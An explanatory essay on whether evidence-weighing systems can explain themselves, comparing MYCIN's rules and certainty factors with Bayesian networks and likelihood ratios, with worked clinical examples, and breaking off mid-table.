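# Can a system that weighs evidence explain itself? Weighted rules, Bayesian expert systems and neural networks

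## Rules, weights and the question of explanation

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field, such as the diagnosis of infections, using stored knowledge and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The best-known early ones, from the 1970s, used if-then rules. Since then programmers have also built advisory systems from probabilities and neural networks. Most of these systems handle uncertain evidence by using numbers to represent how much a symptom or laboratory result counts towards a diagnosis, and then combining those numbers. A doctor who gets the diagnosis will often want the reasons too. People who build and study such systems disagree about whether the numbers can supply reasons that a person could inspect, and whether one could write those reasons down as rules.

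### Rules, Bayesian networks and neural networks

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the program, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and associations of the field, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. Most of MYCIN's knowledge took the form of rules such as "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". If one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C, the engine can chain them to conclude C for a patient with A. An engine can work forwards from the data, or start from the question of whether C holds and work back to the data needed to answer it, asking the user for whatever is missing.

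*Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel, 2001) describes Hepar-RB, a rule-based program for diagnosing liver disease, and compares it with a Bayesian network. Under one of its rules, the program diagnoses primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the small bile ducts, when the disorder is chronic and obstructs the flow of bile, the patient is a woman over 40, and she has either Raynaud's phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold) or burning eyes together with a dry mouth. Not every such patient has the disease, so the developers asked a liver specialist to rate his belief in statements of this kind on a scale from −100 to 100. This was common practice. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, describes how researchers who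 applied rules to uncertain fields such as mineral exploration and medicine gave each rule a number for the strength of the link between its condition and its conclusion.

A Bayesian network instead stores knowledge as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows for direct dependence. The arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities given the variables whose arrows point to it. In the rival program, Hepar-BN, arrows run from cirrhosis and from low blood protein to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly. These arrows run from cause to effect, whereas the rule in Hepar-RB runs from signs to disease. To infer cirrhosis from ascites, Hepar-BN has to reason against the direction of the arrows, which it does using probability theory.

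The graph also greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Eighteen yes-or-no variables have 262,144 possible combinations of values, and without a graph nearly every combination would need its own probability. For a fragment of Hepar-BN with 18 variables, Onísko and colleagues calculate that 43 numbers would be enough, provided each cause acts on its effect independently of the other causes. They add that a Bayesian network, unlike a set of rules, is not meant to reproduce the way an expert thinks.

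A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training on examples sets the weights, so no expert writes them down, and the units between input and output have no labels. It is also not obvious what the network's parts are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of research on the inner workings of trained networks, points out that networks do not naturally divide into the components of their architecture.

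### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic of evidence is easiest to see with a single hypothesis H, say that a patient has a certain disease, and a single finding E. The probability of H before anyone considers the evidence of the case is the prior. The probability afterwards, the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the finding if the patient has the disease. One can write the same equation for the hypothesis that the patient does not have it, and then divide the first equation by the second. P(E), which is often awkward to estimate, stands in both and cancels:

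P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The fractions on the far left and far right are odds. The odds on a hypothesis with probability p are p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 1/10 makes odds of 1/9, a probability of 1/2 makes odds of 1, and 9/10 makes 9. The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In words, then:

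posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a finding with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) derive the rule this way in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, also a paper from the 1980s, to separate two quantities that builders of expert systems had confused. These are the posterior, which measures how strongly one should believe something, and the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a finding should change that belief. Anyone who asks what the number on a rule means must first find out which of the two it is.

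Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the "weight of evidence". The statistician I. J. Good, who surveyed the idea in *Weight of Evidence*, stated the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. He pictured the scales of the goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the phrase in 1878, and Horvitz and Heckerman credit him with the quantity too, though Good thought Peirce had defined it incorrectly. Alan Turing arrived at it independently while breaking codes in 1941 and introduced a unit, the deciban. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, which Good estimated to be about the smallest weight of evidence that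 human judgement can perceive.

### A small medical example

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and a doctor can check for three findings, A, B and C. The figures are invented.

| Finding | Among the ill | Among the well | Ratio if present | Weight (decibans) | Ratio if absent | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6 | +7.78 | 0.44 | −3.52 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 3 | +4.77 | 0.5 | −3.01 |
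| C | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −3.01 | 1.75 | +2.43 |

The ratio for A when it is present is 60/10, or 6. When A is absent, the ratio compares the people who lack it, 40% of the ill and 90% of the well, which gives 40/90, or 0.44. A's presence is therefore stronger evidence than its absence. Unlike A and B, C is more common in healthy people, so its presence counts against the disease. The absence of B and the presence of C have the same ratio, 0.5, even though the percentages behind them differ (40 and 80 for the absence of B, 30 and 60 for the presence of C), because the ratio does not preserve the frequencies themselves.

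A patient has finding A, and the doctor has checked nothing else. The prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Multiplying by 6 gives posterior odds of 6/9, or 2/3, which is a probability of 40%. In decibans, the sum is −9.54 + 7.78 = −1.76. Counting patients gives the same probability. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 60 of these have A; 900 are well and 90 of these have A. So 60 of the 150 patients with A, or 40%, have the disease.

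One could write this step as the rule "if A is present, conclude the disease, with strength 6". In a clinic where half of the patients were ill, the 40% would change, but the 6 would stay the same as long as A remained as common within each group as it is here. The table doesn't show how the findings go together, for instance whether ill people with A are especially likely to have B too. That determines whether a doctor can simply add up the weights of several findings.

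### What there is to explain

An experiment in the MYCIN project found that doctors were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they did not understand how the machine had reached it. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, cite this as a reason to take explanation seriously. They also observe that, in a Bayesian network or any other expert system, one may want an explanation of the model, the reasoning or the evidence.

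Explaining the model means displaying what is in the knowledge base, which is the same for every patient. For the clinic above, that is the table and the 10%. The display can teach a novice about the field, and it helps experts find faults. Lacave and Díez mention that developers used such a facility to debug the liver network Hepar-BN.

An explanation of the reasoning concerns one case. For example, this patient now has a 40% chance of being ill because the odds started at 1/9 and finding A multiplied them by 6. Lacave and Díez include two other kinds of request in this category. A user may ask why the program did not reach the conclusion he expected, which findings counted against it and which others would have been needed. Or he may ask what the result would have been if a finding had been different, such as if A had been absent and the multiplier had been 0.44. Testers need such explanations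 even when the program is right, since faulty reasoning can reach the correct diagnosis by accident.

Explaining the evidence means identifying the most probable state of the unobserved variables given the finding. The result can differ from an explanation of the reasoning. The patient with A has a 40% chance of being ill and a 60% chance of being well. If the disease is the only thing in question, the most probable explanation of A is therefore that the patient is well and happens to have A, as one healthy person in ten does. An explanation of the reasoning, however, would cite A as the only reason the probability of disease went up. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor who asked for one and got the other would be badly misled.

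*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) keeps this division and adds the explanation of decisions. The addition seems right, because whether to treat someone with a 40% chance of having a disease depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the cure is, which weights of evidence don't include.

### Where people disagree

In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), Buchanan, who had worked on the MYCIN project, named transparency as one of the marks of an expert system, along with usefulness and high performance. He thought transparency separated such systems from good numerical algorithms. Statistical programs did well on many important problems, he wrote, but there was "little illumination to be gained from rehashing algebraic manipulations of Bayes' Theorem". He wanted people who knew the problem to be able to understand the program, even if it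 did not think like an expert.

Decades later, by contrast, Bostrom and Yudkowsky grouped Bayesian networks with the more transparent systems in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a bank whose program rejects black mortgage applicants although it has no access to their race. If the program is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. A program built on decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in or used to live in poor districts.

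The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan was thinking of a specialist who wants to follow a line of reasoning, and his comparison was with rules in the specialist's own vocabulary. The auditor at the bank is a technician who examines the model, and the comparison is with a neural network. Lacave and Díez would grant something to each side. They hold that Bayesian networks have a clear interpretation, and also that inference in them is harder to explain than inference in systems that imitate people, because it follows the prescriptions of probability theory instead of human habits of thought. Still, a real disagreement remains about what a weighted system can offer by way of reasons. It becomes easier to examine once one splits it into three claims, each of which could be true of a given system while the others are false:

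1. Each weight has a meaning that a person can state.
2. A conclusion divides into the contributions of single rules.
3. The variables mean what their names say.

The likelihood ratio of 6 in the example means that finding A is six times as common among the ill as among the well, which anybody with enough patient records could check. It is less clear what a specialist has asserted when he puts his belief at 70 on a scale from −100 to 100. Nobody intended a weight deep inside a neural network to mean anything, so if it has a meaning, somebody has to discover it.

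For the patient with A, the entire rise from 10% to 40% is due to A, because it was the only finding. With two or more findings, credit for the conclusion can be divided among them only if each keeps the same strength whatever the others turn out to be. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that rules under uncertainty rarely behave this way. If they are right, every rule in a program could have a clear number and there could still be no correct answer to how much each rule contributed.

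The calculation above did not require knowing what finding A is. The blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* objects on these grounds that a Bayesian network looks intelligible largely because of labels on which its mathematics does not depend. This matters to the bank's auditor, who reads "address" on a variable and assumes that it records addresses. Even if it does, the bank's applicants will want to know what else an address reveals.

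## What a record of the rules used explains

Buchanan's remark about rehashing Bayes' theorem assumed that a program made of rules can give better explanations. MYCIN is a good test of this because its builders planned for explanations from the start, and one of the people who worked on the explanations later described in detail what they lacked.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it checked the conditions of each rule with a conclusion about identity. If a condition mentioned something still unknown, such as the bacterium's family, finding that out became a new goal with its own rules. If no rule could supply the answer, the program asked the doctor. As it worked, it recorded its steps. Such a record is called a trace, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues call MYCIN's the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node holds a goal,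 the question or rules the program used to pursue it and, for each rule that failed, the reason.

In one sample consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: the organism is Gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints Rule 37, under which these findings, together with an infection caught outside hospital, are "strongly suggestive evidence" (the program's wording for a certainty factor of 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moves one level up the tree, to the rule that uses the category to determine the organism's identity. The doctor can also type HOW to move down the tree and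 see how the program established a finding. For the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The program could answer questions without understanding medicine, by finding the right node in the tree and printing the rule next to it. It could print the rules in English because they were all built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it.

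After a consultation the doctor could type questions in ordinary English, which the program sorted using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. If he asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program replied that only Rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that Rule 33 requires a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. Lacave and Díez include the absence of an expected conclusion in their list of things a user may want explained. Rules make this unusually easy to explain, because a rule fails only when one of its conditions isn't met.

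### What the rules left out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and explanation facility. He had expected his tutoring program, GUIDON, to be a simple application of MYCIN, and was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

His clearest example is a rule that he states without a certainty factor: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's knowledge base contained none of this. The trace could show that the program had rejected tetracycline because the patient was six, but the program couldn't tell the doctor why being six mattered. That would take a justification, meaning grounds for believing that the rule is correct, and a trace records only that the program used the rule.

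Clancey thinks that, for the most part, the experts had not left out steps of their own reasoning. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through it each time. MYCIN's rule may therefore match the expert's thinking quite well and still not include the justification for the rule.

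The grounds for a rule matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that tetracycline harms only the teeth can decide to give it to a child whom the infection would otherwise kill. Clancey also mentions an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that freak winds had carried from the San Joaquin Valley to people who had not travelled there. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them with its rules.

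A printed rule also doesn't show that its conditions serve different purposes, so a doctor may misread them all as reasons for the conclusion. MYCIN's rule about alcoholics has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is older than 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. The order of the conditions would not matter in logic, but it did in MYCIN because the program checked them from first to last and pursued a new goal wherever it lacked an answer. The first three conditions set the context and control what the program investigates first. The fourth stops it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth is the medical evidence that the rule is about. Clancey found that the vast majority of the rules had only one condition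 left once he removed those that set the context or screened out pointless questions.

The order of the questions is harder still to explain. In one consultation MYCIN asked about crowded living conditions and then about alcoholism. This order reflected no diagnostic strategy that a student could learn, because the program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order they were entered. At a higher level MYCIN did follow a sensible plan. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered which bacteria to treat. But this plan existed only in the ordering of conditions within rules, and Clancey had to draw diagrams of the rule base to find it. In a new version, NEOMYCIN, he and a colleague wrote the strategy down separately, in general rules such as "if there are unusual causes,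 then pursue them". The conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules. Each rule was easy to read, but even the people who knew the program best needed help to work out what many of the conditions were for.

### Keeping the grounds

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives a general reason why explanations omit the grounds for a program's rules. Most explanation facilities translate a program's code, or a trace of its execution, into English. The knowledge that would justify the code is needed only while somebody is writing the program, and the code does not contain it. A programmer can type a justification beside each rule, but it will not change with the rule unless somebody remembers to update it.

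Swartout's answer was XPLAIN, a system that records how a program came to be written. He developed it for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusts doses of the heart drug digitalis. As Wallis and Shortliffe outline in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, the expert supplies medical knowledge to a "writer" program, which constructs the advising program and records its decisions as it does so. Explanations then draw on that record, a model of the field and a set of principles. If one built the tetracycline rule this way, the model would contain the chain from the drug to the blackened teeth, and the principles would include one against drugs that have undesirable effects on the body. The writer program would derive the rule from the model and the principles, and the derivation would answer the doctor's question about why it matters that the patient is six.

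This is a real improvement, but the derivation shows only that the rule follows from the model, and one can still ask what supports the model. Clancey points out that a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. For tetracycline, a few more questions lead to the theory of chemical bonds. People stop much earlier, when an explanation connects to something they already know, but that connection is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

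Clancey considered adding the causal steps to the rules so that the trace would include them, but decided against it. Bacterial infections tend to follow a script: the organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. But a doctor often cannot observe how the organism got in and works it out only after making the diagnosis, so a program that had to confirm each step first would be inefficient or get stuck. Clancey therefore left the diagnostic rules alone and wrote a separate program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the script. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. This explains the rule well, but it does not report anything MYCIN did when it applied the rule.

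### Fitting the explanation to the user

The number of these steps a person wants to hear depends on what he already knows. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusts for this. Whoever builds the knowledge base gives each concept a complexity and an importance, and the user rates his own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's rating and two points above it. If he asks for more detail, it raises the upper limit by another two points. It always mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's rating.

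Their example is the chain by which overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The last three columns follow from their figures and rules.

| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | – | shown |
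| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

A beginner at level 3 learns that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones. A user at level 6 also learns about the steps involving bone and urine. Calcium in the blood is too elementary for this user on complexity alone, but the program includes it because its importance is 8. Where the program skips a step, it joins the steps on either side with a broader statement, so the beginner's explanation is incomplete but true.

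Wallis and Shortliffe support the design only with sample interactions, so we don't know whether real users would find the explanations better. The scheme does show that one trace can yield several honest explanations. It also makes the builder of the knowledge base responsible for deciding what is important, because the builder sets the numbers by hand.

Another of their examples is a rule that infers a cause from its effect. Bilirubin forms when red blood cells break down, so finding it in the fluid around a foetus suggests that the foetus's blood cells are being destroyed. The program explains the rule by describing how this destruction would put bilirubin in the fluid, and then listing other possible sources, such as the mother's blood after an injury. This explains why the finding is evidence and why it is inconclusive, but does not determine how strong the evidence is. Wallis and Shortliffe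 note that calculating its strength would require Bayes' theorem and the frequencies of all the possible causes, which are usually unavailable in medicine. They thought it more realistic to ask the expert for a number.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing held at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who returned a questionnaire sent to a random sample of 149. Almost half of the 146 had no experience with computers. The questionnaire included 15 possible demands on a computer system that gives medical advice, and respondents rated their agreement with each from −2 to +2.

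The demand that such systems be able to explain their decisions to physicians had the highest average score, 1.42. Being available at any time and place scored 1.14, simulating physicians' thought processes 0.64, and never making an incorrect diagnosis −0.45. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen overall, but the relative importance of the items had not changed.

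The survey doesn't establish that doctors care more about explanations than about accuracy. The two items on accuracy were about whether a system should *never* make a mistake, which is more than anyone expects of a human consultant, and no item was about whether it should be right as often as a good specialist. The respondents were also rating systems in general, most of which they had never used, and we can't tell from their answers whether they would have followed unexplained advice that had a good record. Teach and Shortliffe caution that they "cannot generalize with certainty" to the country's physicians, since nearly everyone in the sample had some link to academic medicine, but they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

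The item on explanation doesn't specify what kind of explanation the physicians had in mind. A list of the rules used would fit its wording, and so would an account of the causal grounds. Teach and Shortliffe advise designers to build systems that can justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, and the story about bacteria eating glucose meets both criteria.

### What a trace proves

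Suppose that MYCIN rejects tetracycline for a six-year-old and prints the rule it used. The doctor then knows that the knowledge base contains this rule, that the program has recorded the patient's age as six, and that the rule applied to a patient of that age. He can rely on this because the program prints the very rule that it ran. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output. He can also infer that the rule would not have applied to a nine-year-old, but not that a nine-year-old would have received tetracycline, since a different rule might have excluded the drug for another reason.

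Suppose that whoever entered the rule had typed 18 instead of 8. The program would withhold tetracycline from teenagers and print an equally orderly trace. A doctor might spot the mistake, but only from his own knowledge of the drug. The trace wouldn't reveal a wrong age in the patient's record either, because the program can only trace the age back to whoever typed it in.

A system that uses weights can also produce this kind of trace. For the clinic patient with finding A, it would print the prior odds, the multiplier of 6 and the resulting odds. This trace is as faithful as MYCIN's printout, but it doesn't explain why A goes with the disease, just as MYCIN's printout doesn't explain why its rules hold. Any doctor can compare the tetracycline rule with what he knows, because the rule is stated in words. The clinic can instead check the multiplier by counting its patients.

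## What the number attached to a rule means

The clinic can check its multiplier of 6 by counting patients. It is less clear what one would count to check the certainty factor of 0.8 in MYCIN's Rule 37, which the program printed as "strongly suggestive evidence". MYCIN's builders defined the certainty factor in terms of probabilities, but the program's arithmetic did not fit the definition, and the experts who supplied the numbers often meant something else by them.

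### Why MYCIN did not use probabilities

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's first rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall that they first planned to express these phrases as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule, which most medical diagnosis programs used at the time.

To do that, they would have needed a prior for every hypothesis and the frequency of every finding when the hypothesis was true and when it was false. Medicine usually lacks these figures, as Adams notes in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976). Programs that used Bayes' rule usually assumed that exactly one of the listed diseases was present and that the findings were independent of one another given the disease. These assumptions saved a great deal of work but were often wrong. David Heckerman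 explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016), an overview written long before it went online, that the certainty factor was an attempt to avoid them.

Physicians could also estimate the missing figures, but Adams thought most of them were not used to thinking in ratios of probabilities. He thought they would more willingly decide whether a finding tends to prove or disprove a disease and then rate how strongly it does so on a simple scale. A certainty factor expresses both judgments as one number per rule.

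The MYCIN group knew that this had a drawback. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo outlining five alternative models and favoured one that used priors. The group never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred a "one-number calculus" to a sounder one that would have required two or more estimates for each rule. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had asked early on whether the model was about how physicians think or how they ought to think. Buchanan and Shortliffe replied that it was neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions and that physicians could understand.

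### Combining certainty factors

If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 − x between its factor, x, and certainty, and the second closes a fraction y of that gap. With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the gap is 0.4, the second rule closes half of it, and the result is 0.8. The order makes no difference, because the remaining gap is (1 − x)(1 − y) either way. The total can't pass 1, but many weak rules can bring it close. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 reach 0.65, and thirty reach 0.96. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought that some fields would need a different formula for this reason, though the problem never caused serious trouble in MYCIN's field.

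When one rule's conclusion is another's condition, the program multiplies the certainty of that conclusion by the second rule's factor. If a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program uses the certainty of the least certain one. In Heckerman's example, a rule with a factor of 0.9 concludes a heart attack from chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient's grimace supports chest pain at 0.7, and his clutching at his throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The certainty factor for a heart attack is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

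Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first MYCIN kept separate totals for and against a hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. If eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 brought the total in favour to 0.999, and a single rule counted against the hypothesis at 0.8, the difference was 0.199. MYCIN treated any result of 0.2 or less as unknown, a cut-off its builders had added to keep the program from pursuing hopeless lines of questioning. One rule could therefore cancel all the others, which occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions.

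Bill van Melle, another member of the group, replaced the subtraction. For factors of opposite sign, the new formula was

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

In the same case this gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995, so the contrary rule barely lowers the total. When the evidence is more evenly balanced, as with 0.55 and −0.5, the result is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. From about 1977, all the systems built on MYCIN's inference engine used this version.

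Logically equivalent rules can give different certainties in MYCIN, which someone reading the rules could easily miss. In logic, "if A or B or C, conclude D" is equivalent to three rules that conclude D from A, from B and from C. This remains true in MYCIN if the rules are certain. But suppose each rule has a factor of 0.5 and the patient has all three findings. The single rule takes the most certain of its alternatives and gives 0.5. With three separate rules, MYCIN combines their factors, giving 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third.

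Whether one rule or three is right depends on the findings. If A, B and C are sweating, flushed skin and a high thermometer reading, they are largely three signs of one fever, and the single rule is more accurate. If they are unrelated laboratory tests, the doctor should be more confident after three than after one. MYCIN did not allow "or" as the main connective of a rule, so its developers usually split such rules into three. Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded that the total might then be very different from the number an expert would give to the undivided rule, but they doubted that the difference would matter much in practice. It does matter for explanation, because a specialist could find each of the three rules correct when reading it alone and still reject their combined conclusion.

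### One number, several meanings

Some of MYCIN's certainty factors came from statistics. For example, the rule relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age relied on published studies of how often each cause occurs. Most of the others mixed probability with harms and benefits.

Buchanan and Shortliffe give the example of a rule about burns. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but the rule suggests treating for only one of them, *Pseudomonas*. It is aggressive, often kills the patient and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing a therapy. The rule's number therefore partly reflected the danger of missing the organism, but a doctor who read the printed rule would naturally take it to mean that burned patients are likely to have *Pseudomonas*. If somebody discovered a cheap drug that cured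 the infection at any stage, the number ought to fall, even though the infection would be as common as before.

The factor could also express how much the author trusted the rule. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the author believed in some positive link but was only 20% sure of it. In the second case, more research might show that the link is very strong or doesn't exist, whereas in the first the author already has a good estimate of a weak link. Some authors could have stated their doubt separately ("I am about 90% certain that this strength of association is 0.5"), but a rule had no place for a second number.

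Experts who gave a rule a certainty factor of 0.2 may also have been partly making sure that the program used the rule, as well as describing medicine. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules, all but about 60 of them with certainty factors. Apart from the rules that were certain, the factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. Buchanan and Shortliffe suggest that 0.8 may have seemed less binding than 0.9, and they describe 0.2 as the smallest factor that would get a conclusion past the cut-off. Members of the project argued by email in 1976 about whether factors below the cut-off meant anything.

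### Belief and change in belief

Officially the certainty factor had only one meaning. For evidence E that makes a hypothesis H more probable, Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it, in slightly simplified form, as

CF = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

This is the rise in probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible. For evidence that makes H less probable, they divided the change by P(H), the largest fall possible. The factor measures a change in belief, so it behaves differently from a probability. If a disease has a probability of 0.7, its absence has a probability of 0.3, but a finding with a factor of 0.7 for the disease has a factor of −0.7 for its absence.

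In the clinic, finding A raises the probability from 10% to 40%. The largest possible rise is 90 points, so the factor is 30/90, or 0.33. The trouble is that this number belongs to the clinic as much as to the finding. If A stays six times as common among the ill as among the well and only the share of ill patients changes, the definition gives:

| Patients who are ill | Probability after finding A | Certainty factor by the definition |
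|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 85.7% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 98.2% | 0.82 |

A MYCIN rule had a single factor, which the program used whatever the starting probability. The same problem arises within a single consultation, because each finding changes the probability from which the next one starts. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), a 1985 workshop paper that went online much later, gives an example with a prior of 0.4, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. Taking the favourable finding first raises the probability to 0.82, and the other then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. A doctor who followed the definition would therefore arrive at different probabilities for two patients with the same findings if their test results came back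 in different orders. MYCIN's formula gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order, so the program wasn't following the definition.

The definition also made it easy to confuse a change in belief with belief itself. If the prior is close to 0, the factor nearly equals the posterior. Buchanan and Shortliffe had used this to defend leaving out priors, arguing that when many organisms might be responsible, each is improbable at the outset. That is reasonable for the identity of an organism, but MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 50%.

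Heckerman reports that the developers of early versions asked experts questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" The natural answer is a posterior. In the clinic example, finding C halves the odds of disease, so a patient with only C has about a 5% chance of being ill. A specialist who answered the question accurately would say 0.05, and MYCIN would count C as slight evidence *for* the disease. Horvitz and Heckerman show that treating posteriors as fixed changes in belief leads to the absurd result that no evidence can affect any hypothesis. The posterior given one finding has to change when another comes in, but the number on a rule stays the same.

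The confusion could also affect the program's conclusions, since MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses. Adams imagines evidence that raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. By the definition, the first has a factor of 0.5 and the second a factor of 0.75, so the program would rank the less probable hypothesis first. This ranking correctly shows which hypothesis the new evidence helped most, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the patient probably had.

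### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Adams also found that much of this supposed alternative to probability theory could be derived from it. He could derive the formula x + y(1 − x) from the original definition if the findings were independent of one another in the whole population, among those with the disease and among those without it. These severe conditions limit which numbers an expert may choose. Suppose that one person in 11 has a disease. A finding with a factor of 0.7 multiplies the probability by eight, from 1/11 to 8/11. Under Adams's assumptions, a second finding multiplies the probability by the same amount as it would have done alone. That amount can be at most 11/8, since the probability can't exceed 1, so the second finding's factor must be below 0.04. An expert who gave the second rule a factor of 0.5 would have contradicted himself without noticing. Adams remarks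 that Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned this restriction.

Heckerman went at the problem from the other end. He dropped the definition, kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to have, such as not depending on the order of the evidence, and looked for quantities with those properties. They all turned out to be functions of the likelihood ratio λ. One of them fits MYCIN's later formulas exactly:

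CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is 1 or more

CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1

For positive evidence, one can see why in two lines. The gap between a factor and certainty is now 1/λ. Combining two rules multiplies the gaps, which gives 1/λ₁ × 1/λ₂, and Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios. The two calculations are the same. In the clinic, if the findings are independent among the ill and among the well, the results are:

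| Findings present | Likelihood ratio | Certainty factor | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.833 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 0.667 | 25% |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5% |
| A and B | 18 | 0.944 | 67% |
| A and C | 3 | 0.667 | 25% |

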